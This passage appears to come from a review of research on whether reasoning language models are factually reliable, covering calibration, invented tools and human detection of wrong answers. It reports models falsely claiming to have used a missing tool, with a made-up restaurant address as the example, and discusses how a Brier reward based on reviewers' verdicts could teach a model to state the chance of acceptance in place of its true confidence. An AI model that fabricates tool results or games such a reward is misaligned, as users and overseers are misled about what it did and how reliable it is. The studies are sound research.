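A model's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy if repeated attempts at recall tend to agree even when they are wrong. Yao and colleagues measured this by asking each TriviaQA question ten times. They took the most common answer and used the share of attempts that gave it as the model's confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 0.2.

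The error fell from 0.146 in the base model to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. So consistency became a worse guide to accuracy in the models trained by reinforcement learning alone or by distillation. But these figures don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Yao and colleagues also trained probes on a model's internal activity at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and from 63.2% to 47.2% for R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, but rose from 61.1% to 65.1% for Qwen3-32B. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone and distillation destroy some of the model's internal information about its uncertainty.

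The numbers don't support that conclusion. All six are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA, as are nine of the ten entries in the table of probe results. For example, the table gives a probe accuracy of 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. A probe that always predicted "wrong" would have been right more than 80% of the time. These figures are probably the accuracies of the models' answers, reported by mistake as the accuracies of the probes. Other research in the survey by Hu and colleagues did find signals of correctness inside reasoning models, but the models often failed to use them to stop or correct themselves.

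### Where 200 wrong answers began

In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, Li and Ng sampled 200 of R1's errors on HaluEval and traced most of them to wrong reasoning steps. The next most common cause was think-answer mismatch, where the reasoning is sound but the final answer is wrong. In other cases, which Li and Ng call overthinking, R1 wrote steps that led to the right answer but kept going and ended with a wrong one. The remaining errors included incomplete responses.

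Some of these errors may have more to do with the test than with facts. HaluEval gives two options, so blind guessing should score about 50%. R1 scored 51.8%, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only 11.6%. The two models below 50% either systematically preferred the false answer or often failed to state their choice in the required form. If R1 also had trouble with the form, some of its mismatches would not be factual errors.

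Li and Ng suspect that wrong steps persist because training rewards only the final answer. They therefore also scored each sentence of the trace during training, giving +1 if supporting documents implied it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%, and the model did better than a version trained on the same data with only the final answer rewarded. So checking the steps can help, at least when there are documents to check them against.

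### Inventing a missing tool

A model can also be wrong about what it can do. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied requests that need a tool, a program the model can call, such as a weather service. They prepared requests for 296 tools but gave the models none of the required ones.

In one test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use an address tool to find a restaurant, it claimed to have done so and gave the address 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the other test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

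R1, the AI judge, counted a response as a hallucination if the model called the missing tool, claimed to have it, made up another tool, or answered the question directly. Counting direct answers is reasonable because reviewers had removed requests that a model could answer from memory. The hallucination rate is the share of all requests whose responses were counted as hallucinations.

Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that required tools, having it write out its reasoning before each call. As the model got better at the tasks, it also invented more tools. To test whether it had only learned to call tools too eagerly, they trained the same model instead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools. The rate of invented tools again rose on both tests as the model got better at mathematics. Similarly, training only on solvable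 problems makes models less willing to refuse unanswerable ones.

They then compared finished models with and without reasoning. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent.

| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
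| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct → Thinking | 3.7 → 6.1 | 23.3 → 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi-K2, Instruct → Thinking | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The rate rose in all eight comparisons on both tests, so the direction is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the increase varied widely. Without a tool, it was between 26 and 40 percentage points for three of the small models, but less than 7 points for the three largest.

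### Whether the written reasoning is the cause

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. For a closer comparison, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool tasks, with the same data, reward function and training settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, while the other called tools directly.

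| Version | No tool (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | Average reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied mainly to the reasoning step, not to reinforcement learning in general. They also found that the reasoning version followed instructions nearly as well as before, scoring 59.8 on one standard test, down from 62.4. A general decline in following instructions therefore can't explain the invented tools.

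But the version trained with written reasoning also learned more. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version trained without it. Every training task came with the tools it needed, so the model never had to say that one was missing. A version that learned more from these tasks would probably invent more tools, even if reasoning did nothing except make the training more effective.

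An attempted remedy fits this alternative. Yin and colleagues trained the reasoning version to prefer admitting that a tool was missing, while still using tools it had. Its rate with no tool fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward also fell, to 0.34. Across the four models, then, a higher reward always went with a higher rate of invention. The pattern is only suggestive, since the extra training was meant to lower the rate. A better test would compare the two versions at the same reward. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the reasoning version every 100 training steps, so an early copy with a reward near 0.28 could serve. (Simply telling the model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only to 87.5%.)

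The mathematics experiment avoids the problem of learning to call tools, but it has no matching version trained without written reasoning. It is therefore good evidence that the training can raise the rate, but weaker evidence that the written reasoning causes the increase.

Switching reasoning on and off in a single model isolates the effect of the trace better, and that effect is smaller. With no tool available, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8%, which is about 11 more of the 296 requests and could be chance. Qwen3-8B's rise of 20.6 points with an irrelevant tool is too large to be chance. However, the prompts in that test also differed, since only the reasoning prompt told the model to think before calling functions. Like other on-and-off comparisons, this one can't measure harm that training had already done.

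Yu and colleagues propose a stricter standard for showing that better reasoning makes a model less factually reliable. A single change to one model must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by more than a margin chosen in advance, with everything else held fixed. None of the 58 sources they reviewed for this purpose met the standard. They note that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless. The comparison with and without written reasoning comes closer to the standard than most, but it measures a single 7-billion-parameter model's success with tools and its honesty about missing ones, not factual accuracy in general.

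## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A false answer does less harm when it comes with an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. If a reasoning model gave 40% for a doubtful claim and 95% for a solid one, a reader would know which to check first. This requires calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each and gets six right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points, the difference between 90% and 60%. As a formula, the expected calibration error is

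expected calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, where *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number of answers. The ten answers form one group, so the error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. If the model also gives ten answers at 50% confidence and gets eight of them right, its average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero. The calibration error is still 0.3, because confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points in each group.

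A model can be wrong most of the time and still be perfectly calibrated. If it states 20% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 20 right, its calibration error is zero, although 80 of its answers are false.

A model can also achieve a low calibration error by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but that confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report in *CALIBER* that one 30-billion-parameter model they trained on mathematics had a calibration error of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508.

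### Getting a number

These measures all need confidence stated as a number. "The method worked because it made the model pay more attention to rare words" sounds certain, but it doesn't give a probability that researchers could compare with a success rate, so they have to ask the model for one.

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash rate their confidence in their own answers to 99 TriviaQA questions, then rate the same answers again after a reworded request. The ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers moved from one side of 80% confidence to the other.

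The alternatives also have problems. One is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, but this is usually too high after reasoning because the model is only repeating an answer already in its trace. Another is the agreement between repeated answers, which Meyer and colleagues found less informative than asking the model for a number. DeepSeek Flash gave four of its nine wrong answers unchanged in all three repeats.

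### Evidence that reasoning helps

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning comes from a test about life expectancy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told eleven models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. They also asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the actual probability from US government life tables. For each age inside the margin, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then added up the results.

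The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.48 for the other six (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, before the Claude Fable and Gemini 4 models that lead AA-Omniscience.

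The reasoning models guessed about as well as the other models. Their guesses had, on average, a 54.2% chance of being within the margin, compared with 52.8% for the other models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. But the reasoning models' confidence averaged 53.5%, while the other models' averaged 66.5%. The calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, though. The prompt told all the models to work step by step, and the second group includes some much weaker models, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason at length. R1 and V3 are a closer comparison because they share a base model, and their calibration errors were 0.031 for R1 and 0.124 for V3. The correlations also come from this one test, which is unusual because a model can calculate the right confidence. The life tables are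 public, and the models may have seen them in training.

### Evidence that it does not

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them try it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The table gives the figures before and after the attempt.

| Test and model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-5.4 | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
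| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
| Mathematics, GPT-5.4 | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Logic, GPT-5.4 | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.77 → 0.70 |

On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 because its confidence changed while its answers stayed the same. Kale suggests that extended reasoning can create false certainty. But Claude's increase is the only clear deterioration among the six comparisons, and GPT-5.4 improved a lot on the same puzzles. Kale also tested only short worked solutions, with outputs capped at 450 tokens. That is far too short for a reasoning model's long traces and may have cut off some solutions.

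Kale also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause and found that confidence was highest for those with invented facts, at 84% before solving and 76% after. This result is partly circular, because answers were placed in that category only if the model stated the invented fact confidently, while hedged answers went into another category.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models at different reasoning-effort settings to estimate 400 population figures, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a 95% interval for each. If the models were calibrated, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure. Only 9% to 44% of them did, depending on the model and its effort setting.

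Nine of the models could reason at up to three levels of effort. Overall, more effort did not make their estimates more accurate. It widened their intervals, but not enough for them to contain the truth more often. Model size mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The overall result combines models that behaved differently. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 37% at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of tokens, so its low-effort results cover only the other 11%, which were probably easier. The prompt's wording may explain part of the overconfidence. Models had to give a "95% confidence interval" around a survey figure, and a published survey would give a narrow interval that reflects only sampling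 error.

Thinking has mixed effects on how often models abstain from unanswerable questions. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. In each pair, one question has a definite answer and the other does not, because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early or the question makes no sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking, up from 34% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30% at both its normal and its low reasoning setting. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the version without thinking.

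The thinking models sometimes expressed doubt in the trace but left it out of the answer. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each model and found this in 17% to 24% of them. The share was highest for Qwen3-VL, the model that abstained less often with thinking than without.

These figures measure abstention, not stated confidence. A model that answers every question might still give a low probability if asked for one. The prompt also made a bigger difference than thinking did. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions instead of 30%.

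### What might reconcile the findings

One explanation is that reasoning provides more information about some tasks than others. In the life-expectancy test, a model can work out the probability by reasoning. In mathematics, writing out a solution can reveal a faulty step, and both models Kale tested became better calibrated after solving the problems. Trivia questions involve little to work out, and calibration error on them hardly changed.

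Calibration error also depends on the difficulty of the test. A model that states 80% confidence in everything has a calibration error of 0.1 on a test where it gets 70% right, and 0.5 on a test where it gets 30% right. Real models adjust their confidence to the difficulty, but not enough. In the life-expectancy test, the models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It was much weaker in the reasoning models. For each additional point of difficulty, their overconfidence grew by about 0.17 points, compared with 0.73 for the other models.

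A study that uses hard questions will tend to find overconfidence whether or not the models reason. On easy questions, recent models can look very well calibrated. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested got more than 90% of the trivia questions right, and their calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.05.

It also matters when the researcher asks. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence before and after reasoning estimates two different things:

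confidence before = *P*(right | question)

confidence after = *P*(right | question, trace, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before each attempt, the ideal confidence is 60%. If the model could tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones, its confidence afterwards would be close to 100% for the six correct solutions and close to 0% for the four incorrect ones. But if every finished solution looks convincing and the model states 95% each time, writing the solution has made its calibration worse. This may be what happened to Claude on the logic puzzles.

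### Rewarding accurate confidence

Standard training on checkable problems gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer. Developers can change this with a proper scoring rule, a formula for which the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, then

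expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. In the example of ten answers at 90% confidence, the six right answers score 0.01 each and the four wrong ones score 0.81 each, so the average is 0.33. At 60% confidence, the average would be 0.24.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with the usual reward:

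reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Unlike a reward for abstaining, this one does not require the model to withhold anything.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. Suppose the second term were the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

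Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After ordinary training, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier term in the reward, the calibration error was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34.

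A model can't learn to use low confidence if it never states any. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that wrong answers also mostly came with high confidence. In their analysis of reinforcement learning, the push towards a given confidence value is

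*π* × (*u* − *J*),

where *π* is how often the model states that value, *u* is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the model's average reward. If the model states 40% in one response out of a hundred, the push towards 40% is only a hundredth of the difference in reward, even where 40% would be exactly right.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. They draw 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own outcome (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%. They select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses, but it learns the reasoning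 only from the right ones, so it doesn't imitate bad solutions.

Adding CalibSFT to the method of Damani and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tests. Accuracy rose slightly on both. CalibSFT also reduced calibration error with each of the four other training methods tested.

The table shows how far such training carries over to other subjects. It compares calibration errors after ordinary training and after training that also rewards accurate confidence. Finlay and colleagues' method rewards accurate confidence both before and after reasoning. The figures for Wang and colleagues include CalibSFT.

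| Study and training questions | Test | Ordinary training | Confidence rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five other tests | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| | Eight other tests | 0.52 | 0.18 |
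| Finlay and colleagues (30B model), mathematics | Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Rewarding accurate confidence reduced calibration error on every test, including those on subjects outside the training. After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. On SimpleQA, it got only 5% of the questions right. Its calibration error there after ordinary training implies an average confidence of about 99%. Rewarding accurate confidence lowered this to about 45%, which is still far above its accuracy.

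### Calibration without an answer key

These results give some reason to expect that calibration learned on checkable questions would partly carry over to questions nobody can check. But every test in the table has an answer key, so the results only show transfer from one checkable subject to another.

The transfer may also be weakest where the subject matter is new. When Kale translated the trivia questions into Marathi, GPT-5.4's calibration error before answering rose by only 0.01. On questions about local events from Marathi news sources, the error was 0.421, compared with 0.195 on the English trivia. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but models have probably seen little text about such events. Models have seen no text about the result of an experiment that has just finished, so their stated confidence in an explanation of it might be similarly unreliable.

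Without an answer key, nobody can measure how unreliable it is. Both the calibration error and the Brier score require knowing which answers were right. So does the correction that Hobor and colleagues applied to their intervals. They used the true figures for 30% of the questions to work out how much wider the intervals had to be, and after that about 95% of the remaining intervals contained the truth in most cases. (They put the widening at 2 to 5 times, but by their formula it is 4 to 10.)

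*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects a strong model's confidence without labels, by assuming that a weaker model is calibrated. In one example, the strong model predicts a 10% chance for half of a set of events and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model predicts 50% for all of them. If it is calibrated, half the events must happen on average, so the strong model's predictions are 10 percentage points too low overall. Raising them to 20% and 80% improves the Brier score by 0.01, whichever half of the events happens.

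Kong and colleagues tested three families of 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, using the pretrained version of each model to correct its instruction-tuned version. This cut the calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks. The correction works only if the correcting model is calibrated, or at least better calibrated than the one it corrects. Checking this requires an answer key, which exists for multiple-choice questions but not for explanations of experiments.

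A laboratory could build a small answer key by testing some of the explanations. If it ran follow-up experiments on 50 explanations in which a model had stated 80% confidence, the measured success rate would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The researchers would also have to agree beforehand on what results would confirm each explanation.

Using someone's judgment as the answer key takes less work, but errors in the key distort the measurement. Meyer and colleagues found that the TriviaQA key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so a model that correctly answered eight with high confidence looked overconfident. In a second test, they had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims and state its confidence in each. An AI judge marked 20 as contradicted by Wikipedia, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. The final calculation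 excluded 12 of the 100 claims because Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

Reviewers' errors can also hide overconfidence. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of a model's explanations, but only 60% are right. A model that states 80% confidence in each would look perfectly calibrated. If developers used the reviewers' verdicts in a Brier reward, the model would maximize its reward by stating the probability that a reviewer accepts the explanation, even when that is far from the probability that the explanation is right.

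## Whether people can spot wrong answers that come with reasoning

Reviewers' verdicts can replace an answer key only if reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones. The long, fluent arguments that reasoning models produce may make this harder. Researchers often call such arguments persuasive, which can mean either that they make readers accept more answers, right and wrong alike, or that they make readers worse at telling the two apart.

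Warning readers to be stricter can help those who accept too many answers, but it doesn't help those who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring the two effects separately

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily they accept answers in general. It assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how correct it is, and that the reader accepts every answer whose impression passes a threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Readiness to accept depends on where the reader sets the threshold, which the criterion *c* measures.

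Both follow from two percentages. If *H* is the share of right answers that readers accept and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means readers can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. A *c* of 0 means they favour neither verdict, and a negative *c* means they lean towards accepting answers.

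Suppose readers accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Their *d′*, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, is 1, and their *c*, which measures their bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, is 0. With explanations attached, they accept 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. They accept more wrong answers because they accept more answers overall, so *c* falls to −0.5 while *d′* stays at 1. If the figures had moved to 60% and 40% instead, *c* would still be 0 but *d′* would have halved, and only then would the explanations have made errors harder to spot.

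### Hard science problems with five kinds of support

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of real reasoning traces. They showed people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam with DeepSeek-R1's answers, and asked whether each answer was correct. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged four right and four wrong answers and was paid $3 plus 25 cents per correct judgement.

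The study randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either R1's full trace, a short summary of the trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Another DeepSeek model wrote the explanations and arguments afterwards, so they don't show how R1 reached its answer. The summary condition matters in practice because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary instead of the raw trace.

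The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers that participants accepted, and the *d′* and *c* calculated from these percentages. The last column gives the paper's own measure, false trust, which is the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3 |
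| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0 | 58.0 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers with the trace than with the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones, which is what one would expect of an informative explanation. Their *d′* with the trace was more than three times as high as with the answer alone, and slightly higher than with arguments for and against. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right from wrong.

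The paper also reports that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone, although by its own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute that high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to conditions at random, so participants in the other conditions should have known just as little.

The one-sided explanation comes closer to their description. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but of right answers by about 14, so its *d′* is also higher than the baseline's.

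However, the experiment was too small to show that traces help. The percentages imply 96 or 100 judgements behind each figure, so every *d′* in the table has a 95% margin of error of about 0.36. The trace raised *d′* by 0.42 (±0.51), which could be chance. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 0.2 percentage points (±14) with the trace, so a substantial increase is also possible. The clearest difference is that acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points (±13).

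These margins treat all the judgements as independent, but half of them concern the same four problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones. One unusually convincing trace could shift a whole row of the table. Even if the judgements were independent, a study would need about 75 readers per condition to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.42.

### People who found the trace helpful

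Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the traces. They had accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases, compared with 35.6% where they said no, but their verdicts were right less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Palod and colleagues take this as evidence that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing.

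Comparing cases where people called the reasoning trace helpful with cases where they did not can't show how the trace affected their verdicts, because they rated it after giving the verdict. People have a reason to call the reasoning helpful if they have just accepted the answer, and a reason not to if they have just rejected it, so splitting the data by this rating puts most of the accepted answers in one group. The published percentages imply that people accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones where they called the trace helpful, against 53% and 22% where they did not. These differences may reflect how people justify a verdict more than how the trace affected it.

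A split by familiarity is more trustworthy, because people said whether they could solve each problem themselves before the AI's answer was shown. When they said they could not, 46.7% of their verdicts were right with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 47.4% and 61.7%. The trace seems to have helped people who needed help, though these groups are even smaller than the full conditions.

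### Arguments for and against as a remedy

People who saw arguments for and against an answer could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the reasoning trace. Their *d′* was almost the same, and about 60% of verdicts were right in both conditions. The main difference was that people who saw both sides were less ready to accept answers, so they rejected more wrong ones but also more right ones.

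Whether readers judge answers better with the trace or with arguments on both sides depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose problems so that half of the answers would be wrong, because readers who trust the model do well when it is nearly always right. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 answers are right, and that people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Readers with the trace would then give about 72 correct verdicts, and readers with arguments on both sides about 66. If only 10 answers were right, readers with the trace would give 49 correct verdicts and readers with the arguments 55.

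One of the study's examples suggests why two-sided arguments may do little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument against an answer improves *d′* only if it is more convincing when the answer is wrong. In the example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed errors that someone could make, such as mishandling a substitution, getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A model could write such a list about almost any calculation, so readers who took it seriously would become warier of right answers too.

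### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment and found a clear change in how readily people accept an AI's answers. They gave 308 American adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw an AI's answer before submitting their own. Half of the answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, which ChatGPT had written after being told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. Half of the answers came with three links to sources.

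The table counts an answer as accepted if the participant submitted the same one, and gives percentages in the first two columns of figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.10 | −0.79 |

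The negative values of *d′* mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. On such questions the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Consistent with this, an explanation without sources lowered *c* by 0.25 (margin of error about 0.16), meaning people accepted answers more readily. It changed *d′* by +0.17 (±0.31), so there is no sign that explanations made people worse at telling right from wrong. Sources, by contrast, raised *d′* by 0.49 (±0.30) and hardly changed readiness to accept.

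Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, though. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who clicked submitted the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which made them better than those given by the models Fan and colleagues tested when those models had to cite sources.

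Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions may not account for all of this difference, because they arose by accident in three questions that may also have differed in other ways.

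ChatGPT wrote the explanations in this experiment to defend an answer it had been given, so they are more like the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues used than like a trace. Explanations written this way are less likely to include the false starts and doubts that can appear in a trace and may help a reader.

### Length, tone and layout

Reasoning models write at length, and length alone seems to make people more confident that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

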